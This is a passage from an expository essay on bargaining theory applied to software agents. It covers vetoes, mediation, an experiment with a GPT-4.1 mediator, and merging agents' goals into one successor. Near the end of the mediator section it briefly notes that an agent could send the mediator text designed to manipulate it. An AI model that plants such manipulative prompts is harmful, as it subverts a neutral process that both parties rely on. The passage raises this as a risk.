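If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a joint gain of 0.2. If the object is instead worth 0.8 to the buyer, the offer rises to about 0.62 and they trade at about 0.57.

To calculate the average loss, let *g* be the possible gain, *b* − *s*. For positive values of *g*, its probability density is 1 − *g*. Trading whenever *g* is positive would produce an average gain of

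∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6

Starting the integral at 1/4 instead of 0 gives an average gain of 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 that fully efficient trade would produce. The traders miss about 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy has a higher average gain in this case. To make trade fully efficient, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average, which is as much as the trades are worth. A broker that controlled all trade and maximised its own profit would block more worthwhile trades, because the traders would exchange the object only if *g* were at least 1/2.

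The 84% figure also depends on the traders being able to walk away. In 7 out of 32 cases, the traders can tell from their prices that a trade would benefit both of them, but the rules forbid it. They would then want to reopen negotiations, and if they expected to do so, they might choose different prices. The theorem still applies when traders haggle over time. Ausubel and colleagues show that when both traders discount the future at the same rate, delay affects their payoffs in the same way as a lower probability of trade.

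Even without these complications, 84% is a best case. According to *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), the same procedure has infinitely many equilibria, some of which produce no gains. But in eight experiments described in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, people captured a large part of the available gains and behaved roughly as they would in the equilibrium described above. It is unclear whether separately designed software agents would settle on the same equilibrium.

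### Larger groups

Adding buyers and sellers to a market reduces the problem. Ausubel and colleagues describe a model with *m* buyers and *m* sellers in which the share of possible gains from trade that is lost falls roughly in proportion to 1/*m*². In a large market, a trader who asks for too much loses the trade to someone else. But when a group needs everyone's consent for one decision, nobody can be replaced, and adding members makes agreement harder.

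Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that requires every agent's agreement. Each agent privately knows how much it would gain or lose from a yes, and these values are independent. Under mild conditions, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes falls towards zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though it is common knowledge that yes is efficient.

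A model in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) helps explain why a veto and private information can block good agreements. A group must decide whether to let a polluting plant operate. The plant would earn a fixed amount per agent, here 0.6, which the group can use for compensation. Suppose the pollution costs each agent either 0 or 1, with equal probability and independently of the others. In a large group the average cost will almost certainly be near 0.5, so the plant is worth operating.

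An agent with a cost of 1 will veto the plant unless it expects enough compensation. An agent with no cost can claim that its cost is 1, so it must get just as much for telling the truth. In a large group, one agent's claim hardly affects the decision, so the group has to offer everyone nearly 1 and has only 0.6. It can afford to approve the plant only when unusually few agents report a cost, which becomes rarer as the group grows. For these numbers, the model gives the following probabilities:

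| Agents | Chance that the plant is worth operating | Highest possible chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 83% | 24% |
| 100 | 98% | Less than 0.01% |

Without vetoes, a group of 100 agents could operate the plant and pay each agent 0.6, which would be the right decision 98% of the time. But about half the agents would each lose 0.4, and the veto is meant to prevent such losses.

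Pesendorfer's main result is a reply to Mailath and Postlewaite. If a common factor affects everyone's costs, such as a scientific finding about the pollution, each agent can infer something about the others' costs from its own. A mediator can then promise agents with high costs a payment that they receive only if everyone reports a high cost. Agents with low costs think this is very unlikely, so they have little reason to lie. In large groups, the plant can operate whenever it is worthwhile, provided the mediator only has to break even on average. The scheme relies on huge payments in a very rare event, so an agent with a high cost will usually receive nothing. It accepts the scheme because its expected compensation is high enough.

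Lehrer and Neeman responded that correlation may not help if it is only local, meaning that an agent can infer something about its neighbours' values from its own but almost nothing about the group as a whole. They showed that if a rule depends on what agents report but not on which agent reports it, the outcome stops depending on the agents' preferences as the group grows, so either nothing changes or some agents are forced to accept a loss. The two results are compatible because Pesendorfer assumes a factor that affects the whole group. Lehrer and Neeman also argue that rules that account for how each agent is related to every other would be too complex for large groups. This may be less of an obstacle for software, but the designer would still need to know what each agent believes about each of the others.

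Another reply applies when a group can exclude agents who don't pay. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, found that large groups can then often provide a shared good by charging a fixed fee and admitting anyone who pays. Agents have no reason to lie about their values, but the group turns away some who could have benefited at no extra cost. This method could work for access to a computing cluster, but not for pollution, because the group can't exempt an agent from the harm. Norman also notes that the pessimistic result depends on the total cost growing with the group. If the cost stays fixed and nobody is harmed, a large enough group can cover it with a tiny contribution from each agent.

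### Vetoes and sharing evidence

Agents may also have private information about which option is best for the group. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) found that a unanimity rule can discourage them from sharing it, even though they have to convince everyone.

In one example, three jurors each have one piece of evidence, which points towards guilt or innocence but isn't conclusive. A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while a less cautious one wants to convict if at least one does. No juror knows how cautious the others are. The jurors announce their evidence and then vote, and a conviction requires all three votes.

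Suppose a less cautious juror has evidence of innocence and expects the others to be honest. Its announcement affects the verdict only if both other jurors have evidence of guilt and at least one of them is cautious. In that case it wants a conviction, so it does better by falsely announcing evidence of guilt. Lying carries no risk because, if the others announce evidence of innocence instead, the juror can still veto a conviction by voting to acquit.

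Under majority rule, lying can backfire. If the other two jurors are both less cautious and both have evidence of innocence, the lie leads them to convict someone all three would have wanted to acquit. Suppose jurors are equally likely to be of either type and each piece of evidence is right 80% of the time. For a less cautious juror with evidence of innocence, lying is then about three times as likely to cause a bad verdict as a good one, so that juror tells the truth.

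Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved a general version for decisions between two options. They assumed that any combination of preferences and evidence is possible, that some evidence would convince everyone to change the status quo, and that everyone agrees which way each piece of evidence points. Under unanimity, agents can be expected to reveal all their evidence only if it is common knowledge that they would always want the same decision given the same evidence. The theorem doesn't rule out partial sharing. In their model, uncertainty about preferences makes full sharing possible under majority rule when agents might disagree. Requiring agents to disclose their objectives first could therefore make them less honest about the evidence, though whether language-model agents behave this way is an empirical question.

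The result also depends on agents being unable to check one another's statements. If they can prove what they know, a unanimity rule may encourage them to share it, because supporters of a change have to convince its most reluctant opponent, who can treat missing evidence as a bad sign. Agents that can show one another logs or test results are in a better position than the jurors.

*Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) describes earlier research in which majority rule makes good use of voters' information in large groups, while unanimity always leads to some mistaken decisions. Yet many institutions require unanimity. Under a US law of 1939, for example, a company can restructure its outstanding debt only if all its creditors agree. The earlier research treated the proposal as fixed. But an agent that needs everyone's consent has a reason to write a better proposal, because it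 can't ignore the members who lose most from it, as it could if it needed only a majority.

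## Synthesis: building a proposal that every agent prefers

When every existing proposal faces a veto, the agents can write a new one. *Synthesis* means using the differences in the agents' priorities to construct a proposal that all of them prefer to the existing ones. The result can often be better for every agent than the obvious compromise of setting each disputed term halfway between the two sides' demands.

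Suppose one software agent is buying a machine for a factory and another is selling it for the manufacturer. They agree on the price but not on the delivery date (2 to 10 weeks away) or the payment date (0 to 90 days after delivery). The factory is losing orders without the machine, and the manufacturer is short of cash. Moving from the slowest delivery to the fastest is worth 8 to the buyer and makes the seller 3 worse off. Moving from the latest payment to the earliest is worth 7 to the seller and makes the buyer 2 worse off. Gains and losses are proportional for dates in between.

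| Package | Delivery | Payment | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's demand | 2 weeks | 90 days after delivery | 10 | 0 |
| Seller's demand | 10 weeks | On delivery | 0 | 10 |
| Halfway | 6 weeks | 45 days after delivery | 5 | 5 |
| Trade | 2 weeks | On delivery | 8 | 7 |
| No deal | – | – | 3 | 3 |

Each agent would veto the other's demand because it can get 3 by walking away. Both could accept the halfway package, but both do better if the seller gives way on delivery and the buyer on payment, because each then concedes the issue it values less. Nash's rule also selects this package, because its product of the two agents' gains over no deal is 20, compared with 4 for the halfway package.

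The trade works because the agents would exchange weeks of faster delivery for days of earlier payment at different rates. The buyer would pay up to 45 days sooner to get the machine a week sooner, while the seller would deliver a week sooner if it were paid at least about 5 days sooner. Any rate between these two helps both agents, and moving from the halfway package to the trade exchanges about 11 days for each week. Rescaling either agent's utilities would leave its rate unchanged, so nobody has to compare the buyer's units with the seller's. If the seller also cared four times as much about delivery as about payment, the two rates would be the same, and no change to the halfway package could help one agent without hurting the other.

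Agents that settle one issue at a time can easily miss such trades. They might split the difference on delivery, then on payment, and never consider the two together. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites research in which people kept treating issues as pure contests even as they learned that the other side valued those issues differently. It also cites a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which the parties to about one agreement in five missed an outcome that both sides preferred.

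Software should be better than people at this search. Ten issues with five possible settings each produce nearly 10 million packages, which is not many for a computer. But the program has to know what both sides want, and a buyer that admits how much it needs fast delivery invites the seller to charge more for it.

### Differences that agents can use

Agents with the same priorities may still hold different beliefs. Suppose the buyer and seller are arguing about the price. The seller thinks the machine has a 90% chance of passing an output test, while the buyer puts the chance at 50%. They could replace a fixed price of 80 with a payment of 50 now and another 45 if the machine passes. The seller expects to receive 50 + 0.9 × 45 = 90.5, and the buyer expects to pay 50 + 0.5 × 45 = 72.5, so both prefer this to the fixed price.

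This is a weaker improvement than the trade of weeks for days because the two agents have made a bet. The final price will be either 95 or 50, so one of them will end up worse off than it would have been at 80. The buyer might also treat the seller's eagerness to bet as evidence that the machine works, which would reduce both the difference in their beliefs and the gain from betting.

Attitudes to risk can differ even when beliefs don't. If the repair bill is equally likely to be 0 or 40, a small factory that couldn't easily pay 40 might pay up to 25 to avoid the risk. A manufacturer that sells thousands of machines would take on the risk for anything over 20, so a warranty priced at 22 helps both. Agents can also gain from valuing delay differently. Suppose the buyer owes the seller 100 next year. If the seller values that payment at 80 today and the buyer values it at 95, both would prefer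 that the buyer pay 90 now.

Sometimes the agents need an option that neither has thought of. In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, Howard Raiffa describes a dispute with a publisher who objected to the size of a draft. Raiffa insisted on keeping all of it, but felt that 800 pages was a bit much. They put the excess material on the web. The publisher wanted a smaller printed book and Raiffa wanted a complete one, and these goals conflicted only as long as everything had to be in print.

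### Cooperating before a coin toss

Some goals can't be met together, whatever else the agents put into the deal. The agents could then toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proposed that the agents first cooperate to reach an intermediate state that will help whoever wins, and only then toss the coin. They called this a *semi-cooperative deal*.

Their example involves blocks in numbered slots on a table. An agent can hold one block at a time, and it loses 1 unit of utility whenever it picks up or puts down a block. One agent wants a particular block in slot 1, and the other wants the same block in slot 3. Both also want to reverse a stack of two blocks in slot 4. Each agent gains 12 units for achieving its whole goal and nothing for achieving only part of it. An agent working alone would need 8 of these actions to reverse the stack and 2 to move the disputed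 block.

If they toss the coin immediately, the winner gains 12 − 10 = 2 and the loser gets nothing, so each expects to gain 1. But two agents can hold both blocks of the stack at once, which lets them reverse it at a cost of only 2 each. If they do this before the toss, the winner needs to spend only 2 more. An agent's expected utility from such a deal is

*q*(*w* − *c*) − *k*

where *q* is its chance of winning the toss, *w* is the worth of its goal, *c* is the cost of finishing alone and *k* is its share of the joint work. Here that comes to ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's text gives 4, but that figure leaves out the loser's share of the work, which their own formula includes.

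Semi-cooperative deals can also help agents that would otherwise do nothing. If each goal were worth only 8, neither agent would spend 10 to achieve it alone, but the deal would still give each an expected gain of 1. Two coding agents that want incompatible database designs could similarly build the tests that both designs need and then toss a coin to choose the design.

Agents may prefer a coin toss even when they could achieve both goals. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, each goal is worth 26, and a plan that achieves both costs each agent 24 on average, leaving a gain of 2. Most of that cost comes from five places where the agents get in each other's way. If they instead do only the work they have in common, at a cost of 4 each, and then toss a coin, the winner can achieve its goal at a further cost of 10. Each agent expects ½ × (26 − 10) − 4 = 4, twice the gain from the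 full plan, although one of them will not achieve its goal. The toss is better only because the goals are worth little more than the full plan costs. If each goal were worth more than 30, the full plan would be better.

Nash's rule weights the coin to maximize the product of the agents' expected gains. In a simple toss with no joint work, suppose that winning would bring the agents gains of *g*₁ and *g*₂, and that the first wins with probability *p*. The product is then *p*(1 − *p*)*g*₁*g*₂, which is largest at *p* = ½ however much more one agent has to gain. The rule therefore always picks a fair coin for such a toss, even though the total gain would be higher if the agent with more at stake got its way. An agent whose goal is already satisfied would veto any toss.

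The loser of the toss has done its share of the work for nothing and may want to stop the winner from finishing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein avoid this problem by assuming that agents keep their commitments, but in some cases the loser has no reason to defy the result. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, where two companies choose a message format for their negotiating agents. If both choose free-form language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose a structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If the formats don't match, each company gets −2.

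In the equilibrium that treats the companies alike, each chooses at random. They choose different formats slightly more than half the time, and each company averages only about 0.9. A mediator could instead toss a fair coin and recommend the same format to both, which gives each company 4 on average. The company that loses the toss gets 3 by following the recommendation and −2 by ignoring it, so it has no reason to back out.

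### Mediation

A mediator can also search for trades that the agents can't find by themselves. It interviews each agent separately and promises not to pass on what it hears. It then compares the answers to look for issues that matter much more to one side than to the other, and drafts a complete proposal. Each agent accepts or rejects the draft in private. Unlike an arbitrator, the mediator can't impose a result, so the proposal takes effect only if every agent accepts it.

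In the machine example, the buyer would tell the mediator that it urgently needs the machine, and the seller would say that it urgently needs cash. Neither would have to tell the other. The draft still reveals some information, because a seller offered immediate payment for fast delivery can guess that the buyer is in a hurry. Private voting limits what else the agents learn, since an agent that rejects the draft needn't find out whether the other would have accepted it.

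Yang and Nyarko cite work by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay showing that adding a mediator does not in itself give rational parties a reason to be candid. For example, the buyer could exaggerate to the mediator how painful paying early would be, hoping for a draft that compensates it.

Language models have made this kind of drafting easy. The best-known early system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. According to Yang and Nyarko, it collected the private opinions of people who disagreed and drafted consensus statements for their group. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's, and the groups moved towards agreement. But endorsing a statement is easier than accepting a contract, because it doesn't commit anyone to give anything up.

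Also in 2024, Jinzhe Tan and colleagues had language models choose how a mediator should intervene in a set of disputes. Raters judged the models' choices to be as good as human annotators' or better. In November 2026, Horst Eidenmueller proposed using language models as "Contract Embellishers" to improve contracts after the parties had agreed on them. He did not test the idea, but Yang and Nyarko had already tested it with human negotiators, using a procedure that Raiffa introduced in 1985.

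### Improving a deal after reaching it

Raiffa called this procedure *post-settlement settlement*. Joshua Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes a simple version in which the parties pause before carrying out their agreement and ask each other whether they could improve it for both. In the version that Yang and Nyarko studied, a neutral third party interviews each side and drafts a replacement. If either side rejects the replacement, the first deal stands, so the first deal is the no-deal outcome for the second round and each side can veto anything that is worse for it.

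This makes it safer to reveal private information. Yang and Nyarko give the example of a buyer who needs a web domain before a product launch. Before the price is fixed, the buyer hides the deadline because the seller could use it to demand more. Afterwards, the buyer can mention it, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

Even with a signed deal to fall back on, an agent takes some risk by revealing what it needs. Suppose the buyer and seller of the machine have signed the halfway deal, which gives each 5, and the buyer then admits how badly it needs fast delivery. The seller can't push the buyer below 5, but could hold out for most of the new gain. With payment on delivery and the machine arriving in 5 weeks, the seller would get about 8.1 and the buyer would still get only 5. A mediator that makes a single final proposal prevents this kind of haggling, because a seller that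 rejects the proposal goes back to 5. But either agent could still exaggerate in its interview to get a more favourable draft.

The evidence on disclosure is mixed. Yang and Nyarko cite studies suggesting that people with better fallbacks may reveal no more than others, and perhaps less. But they also cite an auction experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most and could recommend it. When that location was also the cheapest to supply, recommending it before the auction would have encouraged rivals to bid lower. Only 42% of bidders recommended it before the auction, but 94% of winning suppliers did afterwards, when they could keep the savings.

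Another objection is that agents who know a second round is coming may bargain differently in the first. The first deal sets the minimum that each side can get from the second, so they have more reason to fight over it. Hiding their priorities is also less risky, because they expect another chance to reveal them. If this makes the first round more likely to fail, some pairs will never reach the second and could end up worse off than under ordinary bargaining.

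### An experiment with a language-model mediator

Earlier software for post-settlement settlement achieved little. In a 1997 study by Arvind Rangaswamy and Richard Shell, 14 pairs with inefficient deals reached this stage, but only six reopened their deals and three improved them. In a larger study from 2016, 21 of 163 such pairs improved their deals. These systems calculated better packages from preferences that people had entered before negotiating. Participants in the 1997 study said that their preferences had since changed, and that reopening the deal brought back the unpleasant parts of bargaining.

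Yang and Nyarko's mediator interviewed people after they had reached a deal, then wrote a new proposal itself, which they could only accept or reject. Yang and Nyarko call this kind of mediator an "Information Fiduciary", a third party that can receive sensitive information but is barred from using it against the person who gave it. They ran the experiment in January 2026 and published it that December.

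The 344 participants, all adults in the United States, negotiated in pairs by text chat. One played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. Both people in a pair could earn a bonus of up to $3, depending on how good the final deal was for each of them. In the control group, the pair's first agreement was final. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person for three minutes. It could see the agreement and the chat, but not the confidential instructions for either role unless the participant chose to share them. A second GPT-4.1 agent used both interviews to draft a replacement agreement.

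Both people accepted the replacement in 65 of the 75 treatment pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. Among the 319 people who reached agreement and rated it, average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.64 in the treatment group and 4.90 in the control group, a difference of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). People in the treatment group also rated their agreements as fairer, by 0.71 points.

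The mediator kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. It added other terms, which only 12 of these pairs had included in their first agreements. Seventy proposals specified when or how to close the sale and pay, and 65 covered the transfer of the domain and any fees. The interviews also helped rule out terms. Publicly crediting or promoting one of the parties came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 29 people clearly wanted it.

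An 87% acceptance rate is strong evidence that people liked the proposals, but weaker evidence that the proposals made them better off. The study did not score the deals or check whether anyone would value the added terms later. Many of the terms may have filled in details that both sides would have taken for granted, although people in the treatment group did not rate their agreements as any clearer. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that, because the control group had no interview, some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from hearing the offer described as a "win-win".

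The experiment also gives a little evidence that people don't hold back when they expect a second round. Treatment participants knew before they started that an AI system would later look for improvements, yet 16% of their first agreements already contained additional terms, compared with 10% in the control group. But they negotiated only once, for small stakes. Software agents that had been through thousands of such negotiations might learn to exploit the second round.

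There are other reasons to expect different results if the parties are AI agents. Some of the gain probably arose because people wrote down only a price, and an agent that routinely checks every term would leave less for a mediator to add. People may also confide in a machine because they don't fear its judgement, but this is unlikely to matter to an AI agent. An agent could tell the mediator whatever its principal thinks will produce the best draft, or include text designed to manipulate the model. Yang and Nyarko cite research in which people exploited language-model negotiators with adversarial prompts. Their mediator doesn't bargain, but it reads what the parties write, so such prompts might work on it too.

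Unanimous acceptance would be harder in larger groups. About 93% of the individual decisions in the experiment were acceptances. If each party accepted independently at that rate, three parties would all accept about 80% of the time, and ten parties about 47%. This assumes the mediator could still find proposals that were just as attractive to everyone.

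## Merging several objectives into one

A mediator settles one dispute at a time, so the agents may come into conflict again. Software agents could instead build a single successor, hand over everything they control and shut down. The research, finance and security agents would first have to agree on the successor's goals, but they would never have to negotiate again after that, because one program would run the cluster for all three teams.

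### A weighted sum of utilities

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that narrows the choice. He had a society and its members in mind, but the theorem applies equally to a successor and the agents that build it. It assumes that the agents and the successor all rank lotteries by expected utility and all use the same probabilities. It also assumes that the successor is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every agent is. As Mongin (1994) states the result, the successor's utility must then have the form

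*u*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b*

If two lotteries give every agent the same expected utility, the successor must rate them equally, so its utility can depend only on the agents' utilities. A 50–50 lottery has the average utility of its two outcomes, both for each agent and for the successor. The formula that turns the agents' utilities into the successor's must therefore preserve these averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does. If the successor must also prefer anything that helps one agent and hurts none, the weights can all be positive.

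A successor that maximises expected utility and leaves no joint gain unused therefore maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities. This still holds approximately if the successor falls slightly short of using every joint gain. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a successor that may rate an option up to ε below another even though no agent considers it worse. Its utility function differs from some weighted sum by at most ε/2.

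The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the agents have to bargain over them. With equal weights in the cluster example, Plans A and B tie for the highest total. Slightly more weight on research makes the successor choose A, which security would veto, and slightly more on finance or security makes it choose B, which research would veto. C and D are the only plans that all three teams would accept as sure outcomes, but no weights would make the successor choose either, because some lottery between A and B is better for all three teams than C or D. When A and B tie, the successor is indifferent between tossing a coin and simply picking one.

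Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use axioms to derive a way to set the weights. One axiom requires the rule to ignore which agent holds which preferences. They rescale each agent's utilities so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, then add up the agents' rescaled utilities for each option. In one version the scale covers only the feasible options, and in the other it covers every possible option. If reaching no deal counts as a feasible option in the cluster example, the first version gives B a score of 2, C about 1.74 and A 1.5. Research would refuse to build a successor that chose B, even though the rule treats all three agents alike.

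Peitler and Schlag also point out that no single expected-utility preference can reproduce the choices of Nash's rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Agents that bargain by either rule may want different weights when their options change, but a successor with fixed weights keeps the old ones.

### When the agents disagree about the facts

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a machine-learning paper, warns that the theorem fails if the agents use their own subjective probabilities. According to Peitler and Schlag, later work by Mongin showed that a successor with a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can't, in general, respect the unanimous preferences of agents whose beliefs differ. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that, in a model where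 agents can be unsure of the probabilities, even slight differences in belief can force the successor to follow one agent's preferences and ignore the rest.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) worked out what the successor should do instead. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake between them or give it all to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob assigns the opposite probabilities.

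Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is below a third, the robot always gives the cake to Bob. Between a third and two thirds, it always splits the cake, and above two thirds, it always gives the cake to Alice. Breaking ties at the two boundaries doesn't produce the policy either.

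Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy has two features. It uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It also multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed:

new weight of party *i* ∝ *w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ(observations)

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 90% and 10% of the total. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. If they had each been only 60% sure of their predictions, giving it all to Alice would have scored 18, and the robot would have split it.

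The proof treats the robot as if a hidden coin toss had decided whether Alice or Bob has the correct beliefs and utilities. A red cake is evidence that the coin favoured Alice, so Bayesian updating shifts the robot towards her goals as well as her predictions. If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, no observation favours either of them, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The shift can become extreme. Suppose Alice gives each of ten independent events a 60% chance and Bob gives each 40%. If all ten happen, Alice's share of the weight rises from 50% to about 98%. Both agreed to this at the start because each expected to be the better forecaster, but Bob would now prefer to return to equal weights.

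One objection is that the cake bet helps both parties only because they disagree. Under any single probability *q* that the cake looks red, Alice expects 30*q* and Bob expects 30(1 − *q*). These sum to 30, so at least one of them expects 15 or less, which is worse than splitting the cake. Economists call this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) links it to the difficulty of respecting everyone's preferences at once. Critch assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had instead seen evidence that Alice had not, she might do better to learn what he saw than to bet against him. Critch suggests she could trade some of her weight for that information.

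The result also doesn't guarantee a policy that both parties would accept. A robot that always serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal too, so the parties still have to find weights that leave both better off than they would be with no deal. As they bargain over the weights, either could exaggerate how well it would do without a deal or misreport its beliefs.

### A coalition that keeps its members separate

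In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that agents who merge into a single utility maximiser create a successor that is too inflexible. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent to how it is divided. If it is indifferent, the slightest incentive could make it give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whom the successor will serve, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out. Either of them could also lie about their utilities while the successor is being designed.

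In Ngo's alternative, *coalitional agency*, the members of a merged agent keep their own goals and bargain with each other. They would choose a procedure under which each does best by following the rules honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Members could also take charge of different kinds of decision, vote, or delegate to one member. They would bargain over the procedure instead of the outcomes, so they wouldn't need to foresee every decision.

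In Ngo's fuller sketch, the members bet on predictions in an internal market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on what to value. One possible voting rule picks each member's favourite option with a probability equal to that member's share of the vote. Ngo acknowledges that members who can trade votes would then gain by starting from extreme positions, because the others would have to offer them more. In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo applies the same idea to the goals within one agent and asks what would make their agreements binding without outside enforcement. He suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has less reason to expect its future self to keep its current ones.

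Commenters defended the single maximiser. One argued that the merger should put the agents on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of results where no agent can do better without another doing worse. Otherwise, the agents would choose a different merger that was better for everyone. Mergers that reach the frontier produce a maximiser of some weighted sum of the agents' objectives, though the agents may first need to toss a coin to decide which maximiser to build.

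Another commenter thought the cake example was misleading. If Alice's utility is proportional to the amount of cake she gets, she will give up a guaranteed slice for a 50% chance of one slightly more than twice as large and a 50% chance of nothing. If each person has diminishing returns from cake, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities usually divides it between them. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of their share, equal weights give them half each, and weights of 60% for Alice and 40% for the other person give Alice about 69%.

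Ngo agreed with these points about idealised agents but doubted that real ones could carry out such a merger. If the cake goes to whoever is easier to supply, both have a reason to misreport how easy they are to supply, and one that learns it will get no more cake has a reason to leave. A merger on the frontier may also require centralising all decisions. An agent that couldn't check whether the successor would keep serving it might prefer to keep control of some decisions, even if poor coordination then wasted some of the gains.

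The commenters are right that if a coalition is off the frontier, every member would prefer some other arrangement. But the members may not be able to reach it, because private information can make full efficiency impossible, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows. A coalition could therefore be the best arrangement available, though Ngo calls the idea vague and tentative and hasn't specified it precisely enough to test this.

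### Rejecting the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant, whose work influenced Ngo, rejects a different premise of the case for a single maximiser, namely that the successor should maximise expected utility. Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. *On The Independence Axiom* describes three of them as relatively uncontroversial and the fourth, *independence*, as the one the theory depends on most. If an agent prefers B to A, independence requires it also to prefer "C with probability *p*, otherwise B" to "C with probability *p*, otherwise A".

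Garrabrant's counterexample is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California that he would love to accept. These made-up utilities fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose the couple maximises the product of their expected utilities, as Nash's rule would if failing to agree gave each of them 0. Without California, they choose Boston, because 1 × 5 is more than 3 × 1. With an 80% chance of California, they need a plan in case the offer doesn't come. Falling back on Atlanta gives Alice 1.4 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 11.5. Falling back on Boston gives them 1 and 9, for a product of 9. They therefore choose Atlanta as the fallback, which violates independence. Garrabrant considers this reasonable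 because Bob will probably get what he wants, so he can give way to Alice if the offer doesn't come.

The usual objection is that someone could exploit the couple, because they would choose Atlanta as their fallback and then pay to switch to Boston once the offer fell through. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse to switch, because they would keep to the plan they made when California was still possible. One commenter noted that both might do better if they moved to Boston and Bob compensated Alice, but Garrabrant's example assumes that he can't do so efficiently. The concern for fairness is old. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites a 1967 article by Peter Diamond among the responses to Harsanyi's theorem that dealt with fair distribution.

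Garrabrant's position is compatible with the argument about the Pareto frontier. A weighted sum with a weight of 3 on Alice's utility and 1 on Bob's also selects California, with Atlanta as the fallback. But if California was never possible, the same weights select Atlanta, whereas the couple would choose Boston. Each of the couple's plans is efficient and maximises some weighted sum, but no single set of weights fits both. A successor with fixed weights can therefore be efficient in every situation and still, in some situations, depart from what the agents would have considered fair. A successor that changes its weights needs a rule for changing them that the agents accept beforehand.

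### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when merging agents benefits every one of them. They model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes because they treat an agent as predicting what it tries to bring about. For example, an agent that wants to pet cats assigns a high probability to petting cats. They define agent *i*'s utility from outcome *o* as log *P*ᵢ(*o*) because training pushes language models to maximise the log-probability of their training text.

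They compare two ways of combining the agents' distributions, using weights βᵢ that add up to 1. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average:

*P*(*o*) = β₁*P*₁(*o*) + … + βₙ*P*ₙ(*o*)

*Logarithmic pooling* raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Linear pooling amounts to picking a member at random and letting it decide. Under logarithmic pooling, an outcome that any member considers very unlikely tends to get a low probability, which works a little like a veto. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so this is also Harsanyi's formula converted into probabilities.

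A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Here is an example with equal weights and natural logarithms:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 19% | 1% | 10% | 4.9% |
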